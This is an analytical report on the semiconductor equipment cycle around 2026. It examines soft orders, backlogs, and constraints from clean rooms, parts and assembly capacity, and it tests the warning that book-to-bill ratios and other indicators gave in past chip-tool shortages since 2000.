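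The cancellation rates of 30% and 47% describe soft orders, so they should not be applied to a toolmaker's backlog. ASML (2025), for example, does not count soft orders as bookings. Inflated soft orders are more likely to distort sales guidance, hiring and purchases of parts, which all depend on customers' forecasts.

### The safeguards of 2026

Down payments and cancellation penalties make padding more expensive than it was for the chipmaker in those studies. If a hypothetical $5 million etcher required a 20% down payment that the buyer would lose by cancelling, a spare order could cost the chipmaker $1 million. That is a real deterrent, but it equals only ten hours of fab delay at $100,000 an hour. The down payment hardly discourages early orders, because paying $1 million six months sooner costs $40,000 at 8% annual interest, less than 1% of the tool's price.

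In August 2026, Applied Materials said that its largest customers were giving it longer-term commitments and rolling eight-quarter forecasts, which gave it high confidence in strong growth in 2027. It had added more than 1,500 people in manufacturing and customer support during the quarter and was planning another expansion to meet higher demand by 2030.

The chipmaker that cancelled almost half its soft orders around 2000 had also given its suppliers forecasts covering 24 months or more, so eight-quarter forecasts are not new and do not rule out cancellations. The commitments could be more reliable than the forecasts, but Applied Materials did not describe their terms, and its annual report says that customers may cancel before shipment. Outsiders cannot judge how firm the commitments are without knowing what a customer would lose by cancelling.

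Forecasts are more credible when buyers have less freedom to change them. Lee and colleagues describe a contract from the computer industry in which the buyer forecasts its needs 18 weeks ahead. The buyer may change the figure by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that. The order is then binding. Even under these rules, a first forecast of 100 units can lead to a binding order for anywhere from about 60 to 150. A forecast covering eight quarters presumably leaves room for larger changes.

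Long relationships also discourage customers from inflating their forecasts. *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003) finds that this is more likely to work when the industry is stable, both sides value the relationship and the supplier can easily detect inflated forecasts. The industry was far from stable in 2026. The other two conditions probably held better, since chipmakers depend on a few toolmakers, whose engineers work in the chipmakers' fabs and can see how much space is available for tools.

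Orders for tools due soon are the least likely to be inflated. A chipmaker must find room for a delivered tool and pay for it, so it has little reason to accept one it does not need. Applied Materials said that customers had found ways around their lack of clean-room space and had significantly increased their demand for deliveries in 2026. Chipmakers have much more time to change their minds about orders for 2028 and later.

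### ASML and the enquiries for 2029 and 2030

In October 2026, Evertiq reported from ASML's quarterly results that some customers had asked about placing orders for 2029 and even 2030. ASML also said that customers kept raising their short- and medium-term forecasts, mainly because they expected AI investment to be large and long-lasting.

News reports differed on how firm the demand for ASML's tools was. MarketWatch's *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (2026) described order interest, which is not the same as booked orders. Niederste-Berg, in *Neue Bestellungen erst ab 2029*, wrote that ASML's capacity for new EUV scanners was sold out until 2028 and that new orders were possible only from 2029. ASML's published statement said only that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, which does not mean that customers had already signed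 for every delivery slot.

The enquiries about 2029 may reflect real plans. A fab takes about two years to build, and a company that wants to open one in 2029 must choose a site, arrange power and secure scanners well before then. If ASML cannot meet demand in 2027 and 2028, it makes sense for customers to ask about 2029. Duplicate orders cannot explain interest in EUV scanners, because only ASML makes them. Applied Materials was also discussing needs as far ahead as 2030 with its customers, but many of these were probably the same chipmakers, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

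The enquiries may equally be attempts to hold a place in the queue. Asking costs nothing, and each chipmaker knows that its rivals can ask too. Nobody can forecast demand for AI chips in 2030 with much confidence, so a cautious company may want an option on scanners that it will use only if the boom continues. Some enquiries may also come from customers that failed to get a slot in 2028. Their need would then move to 2029, and counting it in both years would double it.

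Both explanations are plausible, and under either one, enquiries about 2029 are fairly good evidence that chipmakers expect scanners to stay scarce. They are poor evidence of how many scanners chipmakers will buy. Around 2000, a large chipmaker bought only about half the tools in its soft orders, which were more specific than an enquiry and covered a nearer period.

Signed orders for 2029 with non-refundable down payments would strengthen the case that the need is real, as would construction of the fabs that will house the scanners. ASML's backlog at the end of 2026 will be only partial evidence because the company does not disclose delivery dates, so a large increase could come from orders for 2029 or from a longer queue for 2027.

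## Telling a tool shortage from a shortage of parts or clean rooms

A firm order shows that a chipmaker wants a tool, but not why the tool hasn't arrived. The toolmaker may lack factory space and trained staff, it may be waiting for parts, or the chipmaker may have no clean-room space for the tool. All three problems produce similar headlines. For example, Lam Research's finance chief said in September 2026 that chip demand was sold out and that capacity was now the constraint (Holloway, *Lam Research says chip demand 'fundamentally sold out'*, 2026), which could describe any of the three.

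A forecaster needs to know which limit applies because some take much longer to ease than others. A toolmaker can hire assembly workers within months. A new fab takes 18 to 24 months to build, and makers of precision parts need two to three years to expand, according to 俊熹.

### The pattern each limit leaves

In the earlier example, a supplier ships 100 tools a quarter and has unfilled orders for 200 when chipmakers start to want 150 a quarter for a year. Each tool takes two quarters to build, and some constraint keeps deliveries at 100 a quarter.

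If the toolmaker's assembly capacity is the limit, the backlog and the wait both double over the year, as before. Parts arrive on time, so the toolmaker buys only what it can use, and it ships tools as soon as they are finished. It can also charge more.

Orders, backlog and waiting times look the same whether tools or one of their parts are scarce, but a parts shortage leaves unfinished tools in the toolmaker's factory. A toolmaker that starts 150 tools a quarter but gets enough of the scarce part to finish only 100 adds 50 unfinished tools to its inventory every quarter. It also misses promised delivery dates, and its costs rise as parts become more expensive.

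If clean rooms are the limit, chipmakers that want 150 tools but have room for 100 may order only 100, so the backlog does not grow. Or they may order all 150 and ask for the other 50 to be delivered when their buildings open. The backlog then doubles, but a chipmaker with space can still get a tool in two quarters because the toolmaker has spare capacity.

| After four quarters | Too little assembly capacity | Scarce part | No clean room, tools ordered when space is ready | No clean room, tools ordered early |
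|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders per quarter | 150 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Shipments per quarter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Backlog | 400 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Half-built tools added | 0 | Up to 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a buyer with space | 4 quarters | 4 quarters | 2 quarters | 2 quarters |

Real markets are less tidy, but the same reasoning gives a pattern for each measure.

| Measure | Toolmakers cannot build enough | Toolmakers cannot get parts | Chipmakers lack clean rooms |
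|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Exceed shipments | Exceed shipments | Match available space, or rise for later delivery |
| Backlog | Grows, with many tools wanted soon | Grows, with some tools overdue | Flat, or grows with distant delivery dates |
| Shipments | Level off at the factory's maximum | Level off, or jump when parts arrive | Rise as buildings open |
| Supplier inventory | In line with shipments | Half-built tools grow faster than shipments | Finished tools pile up if buildings open late |
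| Delivery times | Longer for most buyers | Longer for tools that use the part, with missed dates | Normal for buyers with space |
| Prices | Tool prices rise | Part prices rise first | Little pressure on tool prices; more demand for upgrades |

An outsider cannot tell from orders and backlog whether a toolmaker lacks assembly capacity or parts, and so has to look at inventory. That inventory has to be compared with shipments, because a growing factory always has more half-built tools on its floor. A toolmaker may also react quickly to a missing part by starting fewer tools, which hides the shortage.

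The most convincing test is whether tool deliveries rise when one limit eases. If they rise soon after chipmakers find more clean-room space, space was the binding constraint. If they do not change, something else was limiting them.

### The evidence on clean rooms

In October 2025, Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* listed clean-room space among the risks Lam Research faced. In January 2026, Lam said a shortage of clean-room space was holding back growth in WFE spending. In February, executives on Applied Materials' *Q1 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) also said that customers' clean-room space was a key factor in the pace of investment.

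On Lam's January earnings call, UBS analyst Tim Arcuri tried to estimate how much spending was being lost to the shortage, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. He applied a normal ratio of WFE spending to chip sales, which gave about $150 billion for 2026. Lam expected $135 billion, so the shortage might be reducing WFE spending by $15 billion. Lam's finance chief, Doug Bettinger, declined to give a number because chipmakers were still looking for space and their plans kept changing.

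The estimated $15 billion gap depends heavily on chip prices. Applied Materials thought chip sales could reach $1 trillion in 2026. If WFE spending were 15% of that, it would be $150 billion. But if $100 billion of those sales came from higher prices instead of more chips, 15% of the remaining $900 billion would be $135 billion, and there would be no gap.

Better evidence came when the shortage of clean-room space eased. By August, Applied Materials reported that customers had found new ways to deal with it and wanted many more tools that year. Its sales of chipmaking systems rose 18% in the July quarter to $7.0 billion, then 14% in the October quarter to $8.0 billion. Deliveries rose within months of chipmakers finding room, which suggests that a lack of clean rooms had been limiting them and that the company had spare capacity. Demand for chips was also growing, so the extra space may not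 explain the whole increase.

Chipmakers can save clean-room space by buying smaller tools. Applied Materials' new epitaxy system for DRAM, which grows thin crystalline layers, takes up 20% less clean-room space than its earlier products, so 25% more of them fit into the same area (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). But if the earlier systems took up 5% of a fab's floor, replacing them with the same number of new ones would free only 1% of it.

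Ehsan reported that in November finance chief Brice Hill still described clean rooms as a limit on how much equipment the industry could take in. This fits the company's August remarks, because chipmakers can find more space and still have less than they want.

Toolmakers have a reason to emphasise clean rooms, because this puts the blame for slow deliveries on their customers' buildings rather than their own factories. A German article on the same results, *Kunden können nicht warten* (2026), reported that demand for chip machines was growing faster than capacity, which could equally mean that toolmakers could not build machines fast enough. Statements from chipmakers about why particular tools were late would help show which explanation is right.

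### The evidence on parts

An etcher or deposition tool contains thousands of parts, sometimes over ten thousand, so even very reliable parts makers can delay many tools. Suppose a tool has 5,000 parts and each one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being late, independently of the others. The share of tools missing at least one part is:

1 − 0.9999^5,000 = 39%

A few companies also dominate the supply of many critical parts. According to 俊熹, the Swiss company VAT supplies over 90% of high-end vacuum valves, and five companies supply about 85% of mass flow controllers, which regulate the gases entering a tool. Dry vacuum pumps come mainly from Ebara, Edwards and Pfeiffer. A toolmaker waiting for one of these parts has few other places to buy it.

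The market had expected parts shortages to appear only at the end of 2026, but from April foreign suppliers notified several parts makers of longer delivery times. 俊熹 also cites Korean press reports that waits for field-programmable gate arrays, a type of configurable chip used in inspection tools, had grown from 8–10 weeks to as many as 52. Some processors had tripled in price to 3 million won. Toolmakers were therefore competing for chips.

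In September, *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (Wang, 2026) put the longest wait for critical parts at 40 months. 권's article on parts gives the same maximum, so the two reports may share a source. A 40-month wait cannot be typical, because the reported wait for most tools was about a year. Toolmakers must have already stocked or ordered the slowest parts, or needed them for only a few tools.

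The largest toolmakers showed little sign of a parts shortage before the autumn. On Lam Research's July call, chief executive Tim Archer said the company's spread of factories and suppliers let it get what it needed on time and at acceptable prices, according to StatementDog. At Applied Materials, work in process, which includes half-built tools, grew 30% in the nine months to July, while quarterly system sales grew 43%. Work in process therefore fell from 18.7% of those sales to 17.0%, whereas a widespread parts shortage should have raised the share. The total could still include a few tools held up by missing parts.

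The parts shortage seems to have affected smaller toolmakers first, including the Korean makers of inspection and laser tools that had to wait for components. Parts makers have good reason to serve their largest customers before smaller ones.

By October, Lam Research was less confident. It warned that shortages of clean rooms and components could keep the industry from meeting demand in 2027, EconoTimes reported. Lam's own inventory covered about four months of output in June 2026, down from about eight in late 2023, as its inventory turns had doubled from 1.5 to 3.0.

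### Parts makers' results as an earlier signal

Toolmakers buy parts before they ship tools, so parts makers' sales should rise before toolmakers' sales do. If a tool takes three to five months to build, the lead should be one or two quarters. If a parts maker's backlog grows while its sales stay flat, that suggests it can't keep up with orders and that a parts shortage may be limiting tool output. Fast-growing sales at parts makers suggest that more tools are on the way.

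Restocking can exaggerate the signal. Suppose a toolmaker uses 100 parts a quarter and keeps four months' supply, or 133 parts, in stock. It then raises output by 20%, so four months' supply becomes 160 parts. That quarter it buys 147 parts, 120 to use and 27 to add to its stock. Its purchases rise by 47%, then fall by 18% the next quarter even though its output stays at the new level.

Some subsystem suppliers' sales are also a noisy signal because they depend on a few customers. Ichor and Ultra Clean, two American companies that supply subsystems for tools, each get most of their revenue from one or two customers (Castellano, 2026, *Why Semiconductor Equipment Suppliers Are Crushing Their Customers in 2026*). If one of those customers switches to another supplier, the company's sales can fall even during a boom.

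The early evidence for 2026 is weak. After Ultra Clean's results in February, the investment bank Needham cited improving customer forecasts and expected WFE spending to grow by 15% to 20%, with a sharp increase later in the year. Lam Research's estimate implied 23% growth in January and about 41% by October. Needham was right about the timing, but Lam had already said in January that spending would be weighted to the second half. Needham's forecast was only an analyst's expectation, however, and a proper test would compare parts makers' quarterly sales with their customers' later shipments over several cycles.

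### ASML's expected shortfall

The clearest evidence of a limit on the toolmakers' side is ASML's warning in October that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. ASML was forecasting a shortfall, not reporting missed deliveries. In July, according to 俊熹, finance chief Roger Dassen had said that orders for EUV scanners were building up two years ahead, which the company had not seen for many years.

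ASML put its 2026 capacity at about 65 low-NA EUV scanners and about 130 immersion scanners. The planned 30% increase would bring these to about 85 and 169 in 2027. ASML did not say how many scanners its customers wanted beyond that. Its statement would be true whether they wanted 86 low-NA scanners or 120.

The warning also does not show whether ASML's own factories or its suppliers are limiting output. 俊熹 argues that toolmakers have the money to expand and want to, but cannot get enough precision parts. ASML's plan to grow by 30% suggests that its suppliers can support at least that much growth. The shortfall could also shrink if chipmakers finish their buildings late, because they would then need some scanners later than they now expect.

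### Which limit applied in 2026

| Measure | Evidence from 2026 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Strong, with some EUV scanners ordered two years ahead | Too few tools or parts, or orders for buildings not yet open |
| Shipments | Applied Materials' system sales up 64% in the year to October; Lam Research's revenue up 22% in the September quarter | No fixed limit on output at either company |
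| Inventory | Work in process grew more slowly than sales at Applied Materials; turns rose at Lam Research | No widespread parts shortage at large toolmakers by July |
| Delivery times | Up to twice as long, according to unnamed industry sources | Too few tools or parts |
| Prices | Margins consistent with increases of a few per cent | Weak evidence of too few tools |

A shortage of clean-room space was probably the main limit on total equipment spending in the first half of 2026. Lam Research and Applied Materials both said so at the time, and deliveries rose when chipmakers found more space. Customers' advance payments to Lam had fallen by about $500 million in the December quarter, which would be surprising if chipmakers with empty clean rooms had been competing for its tools. Lower sales to China may explain part of the drop.

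By the summer, waits for tools had reportedly grown by half or more. If clean-room space had been the only limit, a chipmaker with room should still have received its tools in the usual time. The longer waits therefore point to a shortage of tools or parts as well, at least for some buyers. This conclusion is less certain because it relies on unnamed sources, and because early orders may have taken some of the delivery slots.

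A shortage of lithography tools is the best-supported prediction for 2027 and 2028. Whether etch and deposition tools will also run short is still uncertain. 俊熹 cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that most of the new fabs will start volume production between the second half of 2027 and 2028. If toolmakers can fill the new space as it opens, clean rooms were the main limit. If deliveries lag and the stock of half-built tools grows faster than sales, a parts shortage is the more likely cause. If deliveries lag while inventories stay low, the toolmakers probably lack assembly capacity.

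### How a total hides one scarce tool

A production line needs every class of tool, so a shortage of a cheap one can do far more damage than its price suggests. Suppose one class accounts for 5% of spending on a new line, and chipmakers receive 20% fewer of these tools than they need. They receive every other tool in full. If a line needs all classes in fixed proportions:

spending = 95 + 5 × 0.80 = 99, a fall of 1%

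usable new capacity = the smaller of 100% and 80% = 80%, a fall of 20%

Forecasters routinely revise their estimates of total spending by 10% or more, so nobody would notice a 1% fall. Yet a fifth of the other tools, worth 19 of the 99 spent, would stand idle.

Spending would fall further if chipmakers anticipated the shortage. They could postpone a fifth of their other purchases to avoid paying for idle tools, and spending would then also fall by 20%. The same loss of capacity can therefore reduce spending by anything from 1% to 20%, depending on how early chipmakers learn of the shortage.

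If two classes are each 20% short, usable capacity falls by 20%, not 40%. Ending one shortage adds no usable capacity until the other ends too, so a toolmaker can double its output without raising chip production.

### When proportions are not fixed

Fabs can adjust their mix of tools, so a shortage usually reduces output less than the fixed-proportion calculation implies. A chipmaker can speed up the tools it has, move some from an older line or change the process so that each wafer needs less time on the scarce tool. If it has 100 tools of the scarce class, needs 20 more for an expansion and receives 16, it could still reach its planned output by getting about 3.4% more from each of its 116 tools.

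| Response | Equivalent extra tools | Shortfall in new capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% |
| Move one tool from an older line | 1 | 15% |
| Make the 100 installed tools 2% faster | 2 | 10% |
| Do both | 3 | 5% |
| Make the 100 installed tools 4% faster | 4 | 0% |

Small improvements to installed tools have a large effect because these tools outnumber the new ones. Such improvements help a company with an established fab much more than one opening its first, which has no older tools to speed up. The fixed-proportion calculation is therefore a better guide to a new site than to the whole industry.

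Metrology is more flexible than deposition or etch because a chipmaker can measure fewer wafers but cannot skip the steps that form the circuits. If it is 20% short of metrology tools, it might measure 16 wafers in every 100 instead of 20. It would then find some faults later and waste more chips. If yield fell from 80% to 78%, output of working chips would fall by 2.5%, not 20%. A chipmaker would have less room to cut measurements on a new process with many unknown faults.

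Chipmakers used upgrades heavily in 2026. Lam Research's customer support business brought in nearly $2.5 billion in the June quarter, 43% more than a year earlier. Record upgrade sales drove most of the increase over the previous quarter. Many of those upgrades were to flash-memory lines, so they did not add to the supply of AI accelerators. According to Evertiq, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company's upgrades were giving customers significant extra wafer capacity.

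Chipmakers buy upgrades when they lack clean-room space, because upgrades need no extra floor space, and also as a substitute when they cannot get new tools. High upgrade sales alone therefore do not show whether tools or clean-room space are in short supply.

### Data by class of tool

SEMI's data on equipment billings by category is available only to subscribers and leaves out tools that chipmakers wanted but did not get. Outsiders without a subscription have to rely on company statements, which are far more detailed for lithography than for other tools.

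| Class | Public evidence for 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML gives unit sales, capacity for its main scanner types and a warning of a shortfall | Size of the shortfall |
| Deposition and etch | Record sales at Applied Materials; general warnings about clean rooms and parts from Lam Research | Orders, capacity and delivery times for each type |
| Metrology and inspection | Applied Materials expected its sales to grow by more than 50%; KLA gives customer deposits and purchase commitments | Orders and delivery times for each type |

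In August, Applied Materials announced record quarterly sales of deposition, etch, polishing and heat treatment tools, but gave no amount for any of them. On its July call, Lam Research divided its system sales by type of chip, not by type of tool. An outsider therefore could not tell whether etchers were harder to get than deposition systems.

No class of tool stands out in the available growth rates either. Applied Materials' metrology and inspection business was growing faster than its system sales overall. But KLA, which specialises in that equipment, forecast December-quarter revenue 38% above its March-quarter level, while Lam Research's forecast implied a rise of 47%. Both companies' figures include services, and rapid growth shows only that a supplier is delivering more tools.

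Chipmakers also buy different tools at different times. Executives on Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) said that investment in leading-edge logic had favoured advanced lithography that year, which they took as a good sign for sales of other process tools in 2026. Applied's system sales did rise strongly, but one year is too little evidence of a general pattern. If chipmakers generally buy scanners first, a scanner shortage would appear in the data before an etcher shortage, and ASML's warning would be weak evidence of how many etchers chipmakers will need at the same time.

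### How fast suppliers plan to expand

| Supplier | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, low-NA EUV scanners | About 65 | About 85 | About 110, with a further 30% |
| ASML, immersion scanners | About 130 | About 169 | About 220, with a further 30% |
| Applied Materials, quarterly system output (August 2026 = 100) | 100 | Not stated | Capacity for 200 |

ASML's 2028 figures show the increase it was studying in July, because it has not announced a target for the larger increase it began studying in October.

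Applied Materials' goal of being able to double output "by 2028" allows for different growth rates. If it reaches that capacity at the start of 2028, about six quarters after the July 2026 quarter, capacity must grow by 59% a year. If it takes until the end of 2028, about ten quarters, 32% a year is enough. The slower pace would roughly match the company's forecast that WFE spending will grow by more than 30% in 2027, while the faster pace would leave room to shorten its queue.

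The company is planning capacity, and its output could fall below that if orders weaken or parts run short. It has nearly doubled its manufacturing space over the past several years.

Under these plans, ASML's scanner capacity would grow by 69% in two years, while Applied Materials' capacity would double. Lithography could then hold back new fabs even if etch and deposition tools became plentiful. The comparison is rough because ASML counts scanners while Applied Materials refers to all its systems, and because newer scanners can process more wafers.

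Parts makers may be the slowest to respond. A company that began a two- to three-year expansion in mid-2026 would finish between mid-2028 and mid-2029. That would be too late if Applied Materials wants to be able to double output by the start of 2028, and might be too late for the end of that year. 俊熹 reports that many foreign parts makers were reluctant to invest because they had cut capacity after the downturn around 2023 and doubted that AI demand would last. The toolmakers' plans therefore depend largely on parts makers that expanded early or still have spare capacity.

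## How much warning the measures gave in past cycles

Toolmakers and parts makers are more likely to expand in time if they can see a shortage coming early. In the clearest past case, tool orders ran well ahead of deliveries about a year before ASML ran short of lenses in July 2000. Orders also ran well ahead of deliveries in 2002, when toolmakers were delivering about a third as much as at their peak, but no shortage followed, and orders fell by more than a third within a year.

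### How the test works

For each episode, the test first fixes the date by which buyers demonstrably could not get tools. A dated statement from a toolmaker or chipmaker is the best evidence, and press reports of long waits are the next best. Then:

warning = date of the shortage − date when outsiders could first read the figure

Figures appear weeks or months after the period they cover. SEMI published its book-to-bill ratio three to four weeks after each month ended, and a backlog total in an annual report can be two months old when it comes out. The test uses values as first published because later revisions weren't available at the time.

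A reading counts as a hit if a shortage follows within 18 months, and as a false alarm if none does. A measure misses a shortage if it looks normal or falls beforehand. The alarm level for the book-to-bill ratio is 1.2. At that level, the wait for a new order grows by about 2.4 months a year if deliveries stay constant.

### The shortage of 2000

Vision Systems Design (1999) reported in September that SEMI's ratio for North American toolmakers was 1.28 in April 1999, 1.25 in May and 1.24 in June. The ratio had reached 1.34 by January 2000. Orders that month were a third above the previous cycle's peak and set a record for the third month running, according to Shepard (2000). ASML (2000) announced the same month that its backlog had grown from 51 systems to 159 in a year.

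The shortage had begun by 18 July 2000, when the Dutch trade article *Capaciteitstekort bedreigt groei ASML* (Computable, 2000) reported that ASML's suppliers were working at full capacity and that the optics maker Zeiss had no more high-grade lenses to sell. ASML said it could have built 80 to 100 more systems that year without these supply limits. It delivered 368, so the shortfall was about a quarter of its output.

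| Signal | Published | Warning before 18 July 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| SEMI ratio of 1.24 to 1.28, April to June 1999 | 1 September 1999 at the latest | 10.5 months |
| ASML backlog up from 51 systems to 159 | 20 January 2000 | 6 months |
| SEMI ratio of 1.34, with record orders | 24 February 2000 | 5 months |
| Applied Materials' backlog up from $1.7 billion to $4.4 billion | Late December 2000 at the earliest | None |

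SEMI probably released its April 1999 ratio in late May, which would make the longest warning almost 14 months. But the ratio covered North American toolmakers, and the shortage used to measure the warning was at a Dutch one. The ratio signaled an industry-wide boom, and nobody could have used it to predict that lenses would run out first.

The last row comes from Applied Materials' *Form 10-K* for the year to October 2000. Anyone who relied on that report learned of the increase more than five months after the shortage became public. The company also counted only orders scheduled for delivery within 12 months, so if waits had grown beyond a year, the total would have left out part of the queue.

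ASML's backlog, measured in months of deliveries at the past year's rate, gave a mixed signal. It rose from 3.8 months at the end of 1998 to 8.8 months at the end of 1999, which was a useful warning. At the end of 2000 it was slightly lower, at 8.3 months, even though ASML still had more demand than it could meet, because deliveries had grown by 70% during the year and the backlog by 60%.

### The collapse of 2001 and the false alarm of 2002

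None of these measures gave much warning that the shortage was about to end. The table shows SEMI's ratio as first published and, where available, as revised.

| Three-month average | Orders, $ billion a month | Ratio as first published | Ratio after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | 2.83 | 1.16 | – |
| October 2000 | 3.04 | 1.17 | – |
| November 2000 | 2.74 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| December 2000 | 2.5 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
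| February 2001 | 1.8 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| March 2001 | About 1.3 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| April 2001 | 0.71 | 0.42 | – |

SEMI played down the first signs of weakness in late 2000. Orders fell in September for the first time in a year, but a SEMI research director thought the drop was probably seasonal (Semiconductor Digest's *Semi Equipment Industry Posts $2.8B September Orders*, 2000). Orders rebounded in October, which seemed to confirm that view (Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI posts October book-to-bill ratio of 1.17*). When they fell again in November, SEMI's president, Stanley Myers, pointed to chipmakers' plans for 300mm production in 2001 (Semiconductor Digest's *North American semiconductor equipment industry posts $2.74B November orders*). When the December figures came out, Myers expected a pause in new investment, and Semiconductor Digest reported a consensus among analysts that the slowdown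 might last through the first half of 2001.

The revisions mattered at the turning point. The December ratio published in January 2001 was 1.03, which meant that backlogs were still growing, but the revised value of 0.99 meant that they had started to shrink. SEMI later lowered the February and March ratios too, as shown by comparing Vision Systems Design's *Semiconductor equipment orders plunge* (2001) and *Semiconductor equipment sales continue to decline* (2001) with its *Book-to-bill ratio drops steadily*. The first ratio well below 1.0 was January's, which SEMI would have released in late February, when the market was already collapsing.

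Cancellations explain much of the speed of the fall in the book-to-bill ratio. SEMI blamed them for most of the drop to 0.42 in April, when orders averaged $712 million a month against deliveries of $1.68 billion, according to Computerworld's *Demand for chip-making equipment nosedives* (2001). Applied Materials' *Form 10-K* for the year to October 2001 shows that customers cancelled $882 million of orders, equal to a fifth of the backlog at the start of the year. One large chipmaker cancelled almost half of its soft orders in the same period, so firm orders were more reliable than soft ones, but still far from certain.

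ASML had the most misleading backlog. On 18 January 2001, ASML (2001) reported a record 255 systems on order. Chief executive Doug Dunn acknowledged that demand had softened for two months but said it still exceeded the company's 2001 capacity, which was higher than its 2000 output of 368 systems. Less than six months later, ASML (2001) announced that postponements and cancellations had suddenly reduced its backlog, and that its original business might deliver fewer than 230 systems that year, which was less than the number on order at the start of the year. Deliveries of lithography systems, including those of a company it had acquired, fell from 455 in 2000 to 197 in 2001 (ASML (2002)).

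The next warning came in the middle of the slump, when SEMI's book-to-bill ratio rose to 1.28 in June 2002, the same level as in April 1999. Orders had grown for seven months (Vision Systems Design's *June book-to-bill ratio shows seven months of bookings growth* (2002)). This time no shortage followed. Orders fell from $1.16 billion a month to $839 million in December (Vision Systems Design's *B-to-b jumps to 0.98 according to SEMI* (2003)) and $720 million the following June (Vision Systems Design's *Semiconductor book-to-bill dips to 0.93* (2003)).

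The ratio was high in 2002 because deliveries were low. Toolmakers were billing about $0.9 billion a month, compared with $2.6 billion in October 2000, so they could have filled every new order from idle capacity. Comparing orders with their previous peak would have exposed the false alarm:

| Month | Book-to-bill ratio | Orders, $ billion a month | Earlier peak or high, $ billion a month | Orders as a share of it |
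|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 1.24 | 1.45 | 1.63 (November 1997) | 89% |
| January 2000 | 1.34 | 2.2 | 1.63 (November 1997) | 133% |
| June 2002 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 3.04 (October 2000) | 38% |

A forecaster who required both a ratio above 1.2 and orders above the earlier peak would have ignored the 2002 reading. But the extra condition would have delayed the alarm before the 2000 shortage. By the February 2000 release, only five months of warning were left.

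### The memory boom of 2017 and 2018

Memory makers bought heavily in 2017 and 2018, then cut back in 2019. The book-to-bill ratio gave almost no sign of the boom. It was 1.10 in April 2016 and between 0.91 and 1.05 from June to November (SEMI, 2016), yet toolmakers' billings rose by 24% between October 2016 and March 2017. SEMI's written commentary was a better guide than its ratio. In its December 2016 release, SEMI reported a ratio of 0.96 for November but said it expected growth in 2017 from flash memory, leading-edge foundries and advanced packaging.

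This episode is a weaker test of the measures than 2000, because no dated evidence shows that buyers could not get new memory tools. A ratio near 1.0 may have accurately reflected supply, with toolmakers raising output as fast as orders came in. The ratio also cannot be tested on the fall in 2019, because SEMI had stopped publishing it two years earlier.

Used tools for fabs that process 200mm wafers were clearly scarce. In December 2018, Applied Materials' *A Letter from Ali Salehpour* described a sharp drop since 2015 in the number of its used tools for sale, and prices that had risen to at least four times their earlier level. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demand, Lead Times Soar For 300mm Equipment* describes 200mm tools as still in short supply around 2021. The higher prices therefore reflected a real shortage of old 200mm tools, but anyone who applied the same signal to memory tools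 would have expected a shortage just before memory makers cut their spending.

### The shortage of 2021 and 2022

The demand for tools was public knowledge in this episode. On 2 March 2021, *Chip machinery makers emerge as big winners in supply crunch* (Wittenstein, 2021) reported that toolmakers' shares were rising as chipmakers rushed to add capacity. Without SEMI's ratio, outsiders had to piece together orders from individual companies.

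The date of the shortage is uncertain by about nine months. TheElec's list of tool waits of 13 to 24 months appeared in July 2021. Firmer evidence that large buyers were struggling came in April 2022, when the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei reported that TSMC, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC had sent executives abroad to talk to toolmakers. According to Taiwan News's summary of the report, average waits had grown from three or four months in 2019 to 10 to 12 months in 2021, and some KLA tools took more than 20 months. The news of March 2021 therefore came either four or 13 months before the shortage.

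Tool supply did limit some fabs. SEMI's *Chipping In for Equipment Suppliers* states that long delivery times were holding back expansions where space was readily available, so a lack of clean-room space was not the cause in those cases.

Delivery times were more useful for predicting chip output than for predicting the tool shortage itself. On 22 June 2022, TrendForce's *Annual Growth Rate of Foundry Capacity to Narrow to 8% in 2023* reported delivery times of 18 to 30 months and forecast that they would delay foundries' expansions by two to nine months. TrendForce cut its forecast of foundry capacity growth in 2023 from 10% to 8% but left its 2022 forecast largely unchanged. Data Center Dynamics' *Data center semiconductors face supply issues as delays hit chip manufacturing equipment* reported that TSMC had also warned customers of slower growth in 2023 and 2024 because of the tool delays.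 Evertiq reported that lithography tools of the generation before EUV were scarcest, followed by deposition and etch tools, and cited shortages of the chips and raw materials used to make them.

The end of the shortage was as hard to predict as it had been in 2001. In 2022, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, predicted shortages in both of the next two years, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki as *Chipmakers face two-year shortage of critical equipment*. But Lam Research's large inventories in late 2023 and falling revenue suggest that etch and deposition tools became plentiful well before the end of 2024.

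Customers' advance payment balances at KLA and Lam Research had grown by mid-2023, which was a false sign of a tool shortage. KLA's purchase commitments were a better guide, because they had already fallen. ASML reported record bookings in January 2024, but no shortage followed within 18 months.

### The signals of 2025 and 2026

This section uses two dates for the shortage. On 28 July 2026, Chen reported that waits for key tools had grown to as much as twice their earlier length. On 15 October, Evertiq reported ASML's warning that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand.

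| Published | Signal | Months before the July report | Months before the October warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | SEMI survey: half of respondents see longer tool lead times | About 10 | About 13 |
| 8 October 2025 | SEMI expects 300mm fab spending to grow 4% in 2027 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| 22 October 2025 | Lam Research doubts that it will be the bottleneck | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| 28 January 2026 | ASML reports record quarterly bookings of €13.2 billion | 6.0 | 8.6 |
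| April 2026 | SEMI raises its 2027 forecast for 300mm fabs by 26% | 3–4 | About 6 |
| Spring 2026 | KLA's purchase commitments rise 76% in a quarter | About 3 | About 5 |
| 28 July 2026 | Waits up to twice as long | 0 | 2.6 |
| 15 October 2026 | ASML expects a shortfall in 2027 and 2028 | – | 0 |

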